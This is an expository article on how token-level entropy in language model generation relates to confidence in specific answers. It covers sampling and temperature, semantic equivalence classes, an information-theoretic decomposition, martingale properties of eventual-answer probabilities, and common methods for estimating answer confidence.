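# Token-level uncertainty and confidence in specific answers during language model generation

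## Background: probabilities of tokens and probabilities of answers

A large language model writes one small piece of text, or token, at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Token-level uncertainty measures how widely those probabilities are spread. Confidence in an answer is the probability that the model will give that answer, such as "Canberra" when someone asks for the capital of Australia. Both come from the same probabilities, but they can differ. Token-level uncertainty can be high when the model could word its reply in many ways that all give the same answer. It can also be low at almost every step of a sentence even though the model is split almost evenly over the one word that determines the answer.

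### How a model generates text

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are single tokens, while a German word such as *Energieinhalt* may take three. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe generation as a loop. The software splits the prompt into tokens and runs them through a neural network, which returns a score, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, which together form the next-token distribution. The software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The loop stops when the software picks a special token that marks the end of the reply.

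Every next-token distribution depends on the whole prefix, which is the prompt plus everything the model has generated so far. A token sampled at random at step 10 therefore affects the probabilities at step 11 and every later step.

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. In greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, here "all". The same prompt then always produces the same text, which tends to be generic and repetitive. In random sampling, the software draws a token according to the probabilities, so it picks "all" about 44% of the time and "that" about 8%. Sampling is why a model can give different answers to the same question.

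Plain sampling has a weakness. A real vocabulary holds a great many improbable tokens, and together they have enough probability to send the text off course fairly often. The usual remedy is a setting called temperature, written $\tau$, by which the software divides every logit before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$. A temperature of 1 does not change the distribution. In the toy case, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is nearly greedy decoding. A temperature of 10 flattens the four probabilities to between 0.23 and 0.27. The logits are identical in all of these cases, so a statement about how certain a model is of its next token means little without the temperature.

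These probabilities also depend on how developers trained the model. Pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, produces a base model. A base model continues text and does not reliably follow requests. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with a similar request about gravity. Instruction tuning continues the training on requests paired with good responses. Preference alignment then raises the probability of responses that people or other models rated higher. A further stage rewards the model for correct answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Developers use this stage especially for reasoning models, which write out their working before the final answer. This working is called a chain of thought and may be very long.

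*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of one base model: Instruct, which replies directly, and Think, which writes out its reasoning first. A base model's probability of 0.9 is a forecast of how text like this continues. After training with rewards, the same 0.9 partly reflects which outputs earned rewards, so it is no longer guaranteed to work as a forecast.

### Token entropy

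The standard summary of a next-token distribution is its Shannon entropy, named after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. At position $t$, with $p_t(v)$ for the probability of token $v$ and $V$ for the vocabulary,

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v)\,\log_2 p_t(v).$$

With the logarithm to base 2 the unit is the bit. Token entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, $\log_2 |V|$, when all tokens are equally likely, which for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens comes to about 16.6 bits. For a sense of scale, a fair coin has 1 bit of entropy and a fair six-sided die has 2.58. (Some papers use natural logarithms instead. Their unit, the nat, is about 1.44 bits.)

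Entropy is easy to confuse with the probability of the likeliest token, and the two already come apart at a single position. Take a distribution with only two possible tokens, at 0.6 and 0.4. Its entropy is

$$-0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.4\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 \text{ bits}.$$

Now keep the top token at 0.6 and split the remaining 0.4 evenly among four others, to get (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The entropy becomes

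$$-0.6\log_2 0.6 - 4 \times 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.44 + 1.33 = 1.77 \text{ bits}.$$

The top option has the same probability in both cases, and greedy decoding would pick it in both. The extra 0.8 bits come entirely from uncertainty about which of the other tokens would appear if the top one did not. Entropy and the probability of the top option can also rank distributions in opposite orders. A distribution of (0.8, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) has an entropy of 1.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin, even though its top option has a probability of 0.8 and the coin's has 0.5. A monitor that flags high entropy could therefore flag this distribution but not the coin toss.

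*ARES* (2025) stresses that entropy is a property of the distribution, not of the token drawn from it. If the software draws one of the tokens with probability 0.1 above, the draw is surprising, but the entropy at that position is still 1.77 bits. A reported entropy also depends on the temperature. In the four-word example, the entropy is 1.75 bits at a temperature of 1, 1.34 bits at 0.5 and 0.28 bits at 0.1.

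Outside users often cannot see the full distribution. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, used commercial interfaces that exposed only the 20 most probable tokens. They assigned the remaining probability to a single "other" token and noted that this probably underestimates the entropy slightly, because it ignores how that probability is spread among the remaining tokens.

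Researchers commonly get one number for a whole reply by averaging its token entropies, as *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) does. A plain average gives a comma as much weight as the name or figure that the user asked for. Some methods therefore weight the tokens by importance, as *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes, but then someone has to decide which tokens are important.

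### An answer is a class of strings

Averaging token entropy does not give a model's confidence in an answer, because the same answer can usually be expressed by several different strings of tokens. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all give the same answer.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, write out what follows from this. The probability of one string is a product: the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on to the end. The probability of an answer is then a sum over all the strings that express it. For an answer $a$, with $C_a$ for the set of those strings,

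$$P(a \mid \text{prefix}) = \sum_{s \in C_a} \; \prod_{t} p(s_t \mid \text{prefix}, s_{<t}).$$

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.50, "It's Paris" 0.25, and a full sentence giving the same answer 0.20. Its confidence in Paris is the sum, 0.95, even though its most likely string has a probability of only 0.50.

Adding up the probabilities of an answer's wordings can also change which answer is most probable. If a correct answer has three wordings at 0.2 each and a wrong answer has one wording at 0.4, the most probable string is wrong, but the correct answer is more probable overall, by 0.6 to 0.4. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. In their example, a multiple-choice question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the correct option is "whirlpool bath". A language model spreads probability over every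 possible string, including "bathtub", which is an equally good answer but not one of the options. This reduces the probability left for "whirlpool bath", which may then score below a wrong option such as "puddle". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) formalizes an ideal fix, which is to choose the most probable class of equivalent strings instead of the most probable string.

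Someone has to decide which replies belong in the same class, and the right choice depends on the question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, count two replies as the same answer when each implies the other. Under this rule, "in 1998" and "on 1 October 1998" are different answers to the question of when a television service was launched, because the year does not imply the day. They concede that the difference probably does not matter there. It would matter if the question were about a contract deadline.

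With the classes defined, we can also apply the entropy formula to answer probabilities, which gives the answer entropy. It can differ greatly from the token entropy at the same point in the text. Suppose a model is asked "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" and its first token is "Charles" with probability 0.5, "The" with 0.3 and "Darwin" with 0.2, and that every continuation ends up naming Darwin. The token entropy at that position is 1.49 bits, but the answer entropy is zero. If a model instead opens every reply with "The answer is" and then names one of two people with equal probability, the token entropy over those three opening words is zero, but the answer entropy is one bit. The next section derives an exact identity that connects the two kinds of entropy.

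In a few special cases, a single token does determine the answer, most clearly in multiple-choice questions with lettered options. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed models the question and all the options and identified each option only by its letter, so each answer was a single token. They considered it crucial to show the model the options first, because otherwise probability is split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Ending the prompt with an open parenthesis can also help, since nearly all the probability should then go to the letters.

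For short factual replies, *The First Token Knows* (2026) uses the distribution at the first token that carries content as an approximation, skipping spaces, punctuation and lead-ins such as "Answer:". This is reasonable as long as different answers start with different tokens and each answer nearly always starts with the same one. The answer "Charles Darwin" meets neither condition, because "Charles Lyell" also starts with "Charles" and a reply about Darwin can start with his surname.

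A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before its final answer, so the probability of that answer is a sum over every chain of thought that could lead to it. These sums give the eventual-answer distribution, which is the distribution of final answers the model would reach if it kept generating from a given prefix. Researchers can't compute it exactly because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. Instead, they estimate it by letting the model finish many times and counting the answers, or they use a substitute, such as interrupting the model and making it answer immediately, which may not give the same probabilities.

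### Three questions that "confidence" blurs

People call a model "confident" when it assigns a high probability to one next token, when it is very likely to give a certain answer, or when its answer is very likely to be true. These three can differ. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" in nine out of ten runs when asked for the capital of Australia, and its vocabulary splits that name into "Syd" and "ney". After the model generates "Syd", the next token is almost certain to be "ney". The probability of the answer "Sydney", measured from the prompt, is 90%, but the answer is false because the capital is Canberra.

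A high probability that a model will give an answer does not by itself show that the answer is likely to be true. Ma and colleagues explain that a model's probabilities compare a response with the other responses the same model might have given, and do not directly measure whether it is true. The probabilities would match the world only if the training text matched the real distribution of responses and the model fit that text without bias, and neither condition holds. Farquhar and colleagues accordingly limit their method to errors that vary from one run to the next, and state that it does not help with a model that is wrong in the same way every time. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match the observed frequency of correct answers, and it can be measured only by checking the model's answers against known ones.

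Kadavath and colleagues also distinguish between two probabilities of being correct. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a specific proposed answer being correct, which they treat as a question about the world. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly, without reference to a particular answer, which is a question about the model. A model could assign a low P(IK) to a question but still rate a good answer as probably correct when shown one.

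High uncertainty is sometimes correct. Toney-Wails and Wails consider prompts such as "flip a fair coin". Either result is a valid reply, and the correct distribution over replies has exactly 1 bit of entropy. A model that assigns all the probability to "heads" is certain of its answer, but its probabilities don't match those of a fair coin.

### What people want these signals for

The most common use of uncertainty estimates is to flag doubtful answers. A system that detects high uncertainty can decline to answer, warn the user or look the matter up, as Farquhar and colleagues suggest. It can also generate a new answer or pass the question to a human expert.

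Another use is to save computation by stopping a long chain of thought once the answer is settled, since further reasoning then adds little. This stopping rule depends on whether the answer is settled, so low token entropy is useful only as far as it indicates that.

The signals are also relevant to oversight. Farquhar and colleagues present their work as progress on part of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose outputs people cannot easily check. Kadavath and colleagues want models to be honest about what they can and cannot answer, which they think requires accurate self-assessment.

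Much of the appeal of token entropy in all of these uses is that it requires almost no extra computation. The model already computes the next-token distribution, so anyone with access to it can calculate the entropy directly. Estimating a distribution over answers by repeated sampling typically takes five to ten full generations per question, which, as Kossen and colleagues point out, multiplies the computation for every query by about the same factor.

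## How token entropy and answer uncertainty are linked mathematically

Information theory gives exact limits on how much we can infer about a model's uncertainty in its answer from its token entropies. This inference would be useful because token entropies take much less computation to obtain than answer uncertainty.

### The eventual-answer distribution

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, give a formal definition of the eventual-answer distribution. Suppose a model has reached a prefix $x$. Imagine that it finishes the text in every possible way, and that a fixed rule $f$ reads one answer from each finished text. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of answer $a$ is

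$$q(a \mid x) = \sum_{c \,:\, f(x,c)=a} p(c \mid x),$$

where $c$ runs over the complete continuations of $x$. Texts without a readable answer go into a category of their own, so the probabilities still add up to 1.

Estimates from sampled continuations are noisy. With 16 continuations, the estimate for an answer whose true probability is 0.5 has a standard error of 0.125.

Answer entropy does not show which answer a model favors. In one example from Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues, a model favors the answer 12 early in its reasoning and later switches to 18. A distribution with 0.9 on 12 and 0.1 on 18 has the same entropy as the reverse, so a plot of answer entropy might not show the switch.

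### Total token entropy includes wording and route

Let $Y$ be everything the model generates after a prompt, including the token that ends the text, and let $A = f(Y)$ be the answer. Anyone who knows the text also knows the answer, so the pair $(Y, A)$ is exactly as uncertain as $Y$ alone. The entropy of the text therefore splits into two parts:

$$H(Y) = H(A) + H(Y \mid A).$$

Here $H(Y \mid A)$ is the average uncertainty about the text that remains once the answer is known.

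$H(Y)$ also splits up token by token. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so its surprisal, $\log_2(1/p)$, is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. Averaging over all the texts the model might generate turns the surprisal at each position into the expected token entropy there. (Positions after the end of a text count as zero.) Combining the two results gives

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[H_t] = H(A) + H(Y \mid A).$$

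Total expected token entropy is thus the uncertainty about the answer plus the uncertainty about the wording and the route to the answer. The identity holds on average over many generations, so the token entropies along a single generation can add up to more or less than that total.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France. It answers "Paris" with probability 0.9 and "Lyon" with probability 0.1, and it has four equally likely ways to phrase either answer. The answer entropy is 0.47 bits and the phrasing adds 2 bits, so phrasing accounts for about 81% of the total token entropy of 2.47 bits. A second model always uses the same phrasing but is evenly split between Paris and Lyon. Its total token entropy is only 1 bit, yet its answer entropy is more than twice the first model's. Ranking the two models by total token entropy would therefore wrongly identify the second as more certain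 of its answer.

For reasoning models the imbalance is far greater, because $Y$ includes the whole chain of thought. Two published measurements of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, allow a rough estimate. *IAPO* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that the model generated an average of 1,658 tokens per solution on 20 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) reports a mean token entropy of 0.45 nats, or 0.65 bits, on the same benchmark. Multiplying these gives about 1,080 bits per solution. An answer that is a whole number from 0 to 999 has an entropy of at most 10 bits, less than 1% of that total.

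Some researchers therefore measure both token entropy and answer uncertainty. *The Invisible Leash* (2025), a study of models trained with rewards for correct answers, samples 32 responses per question. It averages token entropy over all positions and separately computes an entropy from the frequencies of the final answers. Papamichalis and Ruane cite it as evidence that the two entropies can diverge under this kind of training.

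### How much one token can change the answer

A similar argument works for a single position. Before the model generates token $Y_t$, the answer has some entropy given the prefix $x$. Afterward it has another, which depends on the token. The average fall is, by definition, the mutual information between the token and the answer. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also the amount by which knowing the answer would reduce uncertainty about the token:

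$$I(A; Y_t \mid x) = H(A \mid x) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(A \mid x, Y_t)\big] = H_t - H(Y_t \mid A, x) \le H_t.$$

The inequality holds because entropy is never negative. A token therefore cannot, on average, reduce the answer entropy by more than its own entropy. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) applies a similar limit to whole outputs, in which $m$ tokens can carry at most $m\log_2|V|$ bits about the answer.

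For example, a model might have a 0.9 probability of answering Paris and 0.1 of answering Lyon. Its next token is "So" with probability 0.8, after which it always answers Paris, or "Wait" with probability 0.2, after which it is evenly split. The token entropy is 0.72 bits. The answer entropy starts at 0.47 bits and becomes 0 after "So" or 1 bit after "Wait", which averages 0.2 bits. The expected fall is 0.27 bits, so a little over a third of the token's entropy is information about the answer. Token entropy limits only the average fall, and in the one generation out of five that continues with "Wait", the answer entropy more than doubles.

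The inequality has several practical consequences:

- A token with zero entropy cannot move the eventual-answer distribution at all. The model was certain to generate it, so the prediction already took it into account.
- A token with high entropy may leave the answer alone. In the earlier example, the choice among four phrasings has 2 bits of entropy and no effect on the city. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) uses the name "forking tokens" for high-entropy tokens in general, but high entropy only makes it possible for a token to change the answer.
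- Low entropy at one position gives no information about uncertainty still to come, as in the earlier example of replies that open with "The answer is".

Rare tokens that change the answer are harder for a monitor to catch. Suppose the next token has a 2% chance of changing the answer from Paris to Lyon for good, and otherwise Paris is certain. The token's entropy is only 0.14 bits. Its average effect on the answer is small, as the bound requires, but when the rare token appears, the answer changes completely. If a chain of thought has 50 positions like this and the model never recovers from an error, it ends at the wrong answer 64% of the time, although no position has more than about 0.14 bits of entropy.

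None of this depends on which answer is correct. A model that moves from an even split between Canberra and Sydney to 95% on Sydney has lost most of its answer entropy, but also most of its probability on Canberra, the correct answer. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fall in answer entropy does not imply progress toward a correct answer. The paper also measures how often the two occur together in sixteen models on four benchmarks, using the correlation within each generation between answer entropy and the surprisal of the correct answer. A positive correlation means that the model becomes more certain as the correct answer becomes more probable.

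On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the correlation was −0.32 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 for the instruction-tuned version. For Gemma-2-2B, it rose from −0.53 to 0.52. The authors conclude that training on correct reasoning creates most of this correlation, though the base version of Qwen2.5-14B already had a correlation of 0.78. On the harder MATH benchmark, the correlation was often negative, which they attribute to the problems being too hard for the models. That explanation fits the small base models better than it fits a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model, which is specialized for reasoning and had the lowest correlation, −0.77.

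*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) measures how much information the model's internal states carry about the true answer, rather than about the model's own answer. It derives a lower bound on the error rate that falls as this information increases. Computing this information requires the true answers, which are usually unavailable during monitoring.

### Confidence as a martingale

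The eventual-answer distribution changes as the model generates text, but it cannot change in a predictable direction. Take the probability of one answer $a$. It is an average of the probabilities that $a$ would have after each possible next token, weighted by how likely each token is:

$$q(a \mid x) = \sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x)\, q(a \mid x, v) = \mathbb{E}\big[q(a \mid x, Y_t)\big].$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) compares it to a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal their current holdings. In the "So" or "Wait" example, the probability of Paris starts at 0.9, then becomes 1 with probability 0.8 or 0.5 with probability 0.2, so its expected next value is also 0.9.

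The martingale property also limits reversals. For a martingale that is never negative, the chance of ever reaching a level $c$ is at most the current value divided by $c$. An answer with probability 0.1 therefore rises to 0.9 in at most about 11% of continuations. *Just on Time* (2026) uses martingales in this way for diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions in a flexible order, to bound the chance that a choice would have changed if the software had waited longer.

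Plots of confidence in the final answer usually rise, which may seem to contradict all this. Confidence rises on average because the researcher chooses which answer to track after seeing which one won, so nobody could have predicted the rise at the time. In our example, among all generations that end at Paris, 89% went through "So", and the average probability of Paris rises from 0.9 to 0.94 after the token. Generations that end at Lyon all went through "Wait", which lowered the probability of Paris to 0.5.

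The martingale property requires the same model, temperature and truncation rule (which discards improbable tokens before sampling) throughout. Suppose someone estimates the probabilities at a temperature of 1 but generates the text greedily. Greedy decoding always picks "So", so the measured probability of Paris rises from 0.9 to 1 every time. If the text is instead sampled at a temperature of 0.5, "So" has a probability of 0.94 and the measured probability of Paris rises to 0.97 on average. Text from outside, such as a search result or a user's message, can also cause a predictable shift unless the calculation treats it as text the model might have generated. The identity for total entropy has the same conditions, so the token entropies must come from the distribution that the software samples from, after temperature and truncation.

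Under these conditions, the property is a theorem about any model that generates text token by token, even one that reasons badly. If measured beliefs drift predictably, they are not exact probabilities of the eventual answer. Many common measurements are not. One shortcut is to stop the model and make it answer at once, which gives the forced-answer distribution, and further reasoning may change that distribution predictably. Ratings that a model states in words, or that another model assigns, differ from both the forced-answer distribution and the eventual-answer probabilities.

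Sampling error also causes apparent violations. If an estimate is too high by chance, the next independent estimate will probably be lower, so the measurements tend to move back toward the middle even if the true probability doesn't change.

### Two tests on measured beliefs

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use the property as a test of rationality. A person who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, should not be able to predict the direction of the next update. If a belief of 70% will predictably rise to 80%, it should be 80% already. For many questions, the authors recorded a model's belief before and after a step of reasoning and fitted a line,

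$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_1 b_{\text{before}} + \beta_0 + \text{error}.$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that higher initial beliefs tend to go with more positive updates, a pattern called belief entrenchment.

The experiments covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three types of system prompt. The models forecast events, judged contested opinions from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read their reasoning and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. The score is the slope between a belief and its next update. A score of 0.1 means that a belief that starts 10 percentage points higher gets an update that is 1 point more positive at each step of reasoning. With chain-of-thought reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and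 task. The mean was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for contested opinions. In forecasting, higher scores were associated with less accurate predictions. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question instead, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

Random errors in the ratings can't easily explain the result, since independent errors push the slope below zero, but a systematic error could. Conclusions tend to sound more definite than opening remarks, so a judge that rates tone would give more extreme ratings at the end. GPT-4o's ratings had correlations of 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, on about 20 problems each, but those people read the same text and could share the bias. The slope can also miss perfectly predictable drift, since it would be zero if every belief rose by the same amount. All three negative scores came from paper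 review with a prompt that told the model to stick to its initial view, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, avoid the need for a judge by asking a model to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in a single text, one letter per line, and reading the exact probability of each option before every line. In this setup the martingale property is not guaranteed, because the first and fifth answers, for example, are separate events that need not have the same distribution. With Llama-3.1-8B on a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. They note that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for a martingale.

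Two interventions reduced the drift: putting a few answers from ordinary, separate runs into the prompt, and fine-tuning the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones. Without either, repeated answering had an accuracy of 50% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 78% for asking directly. Putting five answers in the prompt restored accuracy to 78%, but the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.197, compared with 0.107 for asking directly. Adding fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.067. Kim and colleagues conclude that internal consistency does not ensure calibration. For example, a model that always gave Sydney a probability of 0.9 would be perfectly consistent even if that answer were wrong.

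### Splitting the entropy of a chain of thought

Much of a reasoning model's token entropy comes from words such as "Wait" and "So", and it would be useful to know whether these words matter to the answer. In September 2026, Papamichalis and Ruane published an audit that separates them from the rest. They made a list of 71 connectives plus formatting tokens, which they call the scaffold, and count every other token as content. At each position, let $s$ be the total probability of scaffold tokens. Token entropy then splits exactly:

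$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H^{S} + (1-s)\,H^{C}.$$

$H_b(s)$ is the uncertainty about whether the next token will be scaffold, $H^S$ is the uncertainty about which scaffold token it would be, and $H^C$ is the uncertainty about which content token it would be.

Their constructed example has two positions. At a boundary between thoughts, the model is equally likely to write scaffold or content, many connectives are possible, and the content is nearly settled. The token entropy is 2.22 bits, but $H^C$ is only 0.12. In the middle of a calculation, the token entropy is slightly lower, at 2.09 bits, but $H^C$ is 1.94. Ranking by token entropy puts the boundary first, even though $H^C$ is about 16 times higher in the calculation.

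It would be wrong to conclude that connectives are irrelevant. Suppose a model writes "Wait" or "So" with equal probability, then always answers *a* after "Wait" and *b* after "So". The answer has 1 bit of entropy, and all of it comes from the choice of connective. By the time the model writes the answer, the token entropy is zero. Papamichalis and Ruane's bound on answer entropy allows for this:

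$$H(A) \le \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[H_b(s_t) + (1-s_t)H_t^{C}\big] + \Lambda + H(A \mid Z).$$

$Z$ is the text with every scaffold token replaced by the same blank symbol. The last term is zero if the answer can still be read from $Z$. The term $\Lambda$, called leakage, measures how much the identity of earlier scaffold tokens helps predict the rest of $Z$. Leakage lies between zero and the total of $s_tH_t^S$. In the "Wait" or "So" example, it is exactly 1 bit. If the choice of connective never affects what follows, leakage is zero, and uncertainty about which connective comes next adds nothing to the variety of answers.

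The bound is a very loose limit on answer entropy for long texts. The exact version subtracts $H(Z \mid A)$, the uncertainty about wording and reasoning path that remains in $Z$ once the answer is known. That remaining uncertainty can be hundreds of bits over a long chain of thought, while a question with four options has at most 2 bits of answer entropy. The bound is more useful for showing how a connective can influence an answer.

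The experiments cover 23 configurations of models with at most 3 billion parameters, on GSM8K and MATH-500. In the rows below, every model read reference solutions to GSM8K problems instead of generating its own. The last column gives the share of the 20% of positions with the highest token entropy where the two scaffold terms together exceed the content term.

| Model | Scaffold or content? | Which scaffold token? | Which content token? | High-entropy positions dominated by scaffold |
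|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 86.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.8% | 7.7% | 73.5% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1% | 14.7% | 67.2% | 27.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19.4% | 20.9% | 59.7% | 41.4% |

The scaffold share grows with mathematical training and again with distillation (training on the output of a stronger reasoning model). The models compared are released ones that may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. The choice of measure affects which positions rank highest. When R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B generated its own solutions to MATH-500 problems, only 59% of the positions in the top fifth by token entropy were also in the top fifth by content entropy. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, the overlap was 16%. Papamichalis and Ruane predicted this overlap from the correlation between the two entropies alone, with an average error of about 5 percentage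 points.

In R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the choice of connective carried 1.16 bits of information about the first content token after it. This shows that leakage is above zero, but not how much of that information reaches the final answer, because two different next words can lead to the same answer.

Another experiment tested which tokens a model needs to answer by deleting half of each chain of thought and having the model answer from the rest. On GSM8K, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B got 75.5% right with the full chain, 20.2% with the tokens that had the highest surprisal, and 52.0% when tokens were ranked by surprisal among content tokens only. However, the chains often stated the answer before the end, so the model could copy it. With those statements and the final sentence removed, accuracy was 41.2% for the full chain, 12.0% for the content ranking, and 40.5% for a randomly placed unbroken block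 of the same length. Most of the content ranking's apparent advantage at this length had come from preserving the answer.

In training experiments, rewarding a small model for higher content entropy, for higher total entropy or for neither led to no clear difference in how often at least one of eight attempts was correct.

### Mutual information as a training score

He, Zhu and colleagues developed IAPO, a reinforcement learning method that shortens reasoning by giving more credit to tokens that have high mutual information with the answer, given the text so far. Standard methods give every token in a response the same credit. Credit can be divided IAPO's way because, by the chain rule, these token-level amounts add up to the mutual information between the whole response and the answer. On GSM8K, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with IAPO shortened its reasoning by 47% without reducing accuracy.

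The method only approximates mutual information. Before and after each token, the software adds a short prompt that makes the model answer immediately, and it takes the difference between the two answer entropies. It computes each entropy from a single next-token distribution, so for longer answers it covers only the first token. It also measures the drop in entropy for the one token the model generated, whereas mutual information is the average drop over all the tokens it could have generated.

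In the "So" or "Wait" example, the mutual information is 0.27 bits whichever token appears. If the forced answers had the same probabilities as the eventual ones, the measured fall would be 0.47 bits for "So" and −0.53 bits for "Wait". The score would therefore favor "So", which settles the question, over "Wait", which reopens it, even when the answer needed rechecking. IAPO also rewards correct final answers, which works against this preference. It includes a separate exploration term, intended to keep the model from settling on reasoning too short to be accurate, which rewarding informativeness alone might cause.

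## Ways to read a model's confidence in an answer

Researchers commonly use six methods to estimate a model's confidence in an answer. They can look up the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, score a fixed list of possible answers, interrupt the model and make it answer, sample many replies, ask the model to judge its own answer, or train a small classifier on its internal activations. These methods can give very different numbers for the same model and question, often because they measure different things.

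### The probability of the answer's tokens

The cheapest method reuses probabilities that the model computed while writing. Someone marks which tokens make up the answer and combines their probabilities. For an answer of $N$ tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given everything before it, the two usual combinations are

$$\text{product} = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{geometric mean} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Big)^{1/N}.$$

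The product of an answer's token probabilities is the probability of that exact string, given the text before it. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) point out in *The Cost of Reasoning* that this product shrinks exponentially with length, so long answers look doubtful. Ten tokens at 0.95 each have a product of 0.60. Their geometric mean is 0.95, and would be for any number of such tokens, but a geometric mean is not the probability of anything. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, which are equally likely and two tokens long, and the first token of each determines the second. Each answer has a probability of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.71, so the two means add up to 1.41, while the probabilities add up to 1.

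The geometric mean can also hide one doubtful token. If a number has three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.55, the geometric mean is 0.81. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses the minimum, which is 0.55 here, because a single wrong digit makes the whole number wrong.

A confidence score also depends on which tokens it includes. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), the model fills in a form with a short answer and a detailed one. Four-fifths of the tokens are formatting or belong to the detailed answer, so the main score uses only the short answer's tokens.

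A reasoning model's token probabilities for an answer depend on the chain of thought before it. In an example from Welch and colleagues, a model answers "3 inches" to a question about an image when the correct answer is 2 inches. Its confidence in "3 inches" rises sharply as its reasoning converges on that answer, and ends higher than when it answers without reasoning. The final token probabilities mostly reflect the answer's agreement with the reasoning. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) therefore separates uncertainty given only the question from uncertainty given the question and one particular chain of thought.

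Some commercial services provide no token probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), which tested models on the morals of fables, reports this for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. If a service returns probabilities for only the top few tokens, an answer outside them gets none, as *Survey Response Generation* (2025) notes.

### When the first token is not the answer

For multiple-choice questions, evaluators often compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply and take the most probable letter as the model's choice. This takes a single pass through the network, but it assumes that the model is about to write a letter and that the letter is its answer.

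In early chat models, the answer letter with the highest first-token probability often differed from the answer in the full reply. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the two disagreed 51.4% of the time for Llama2-7b-Chat and 13.2% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter version. The smaller model's accuracy was 41.0% by its written answers but 34.9% by its first tokens. The prompt could also distort the first-token reading. When it included a sample question with the answer "C", C was the likeliest letter for the 70-billion-parameter model about 85% of the time on opinion questions, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

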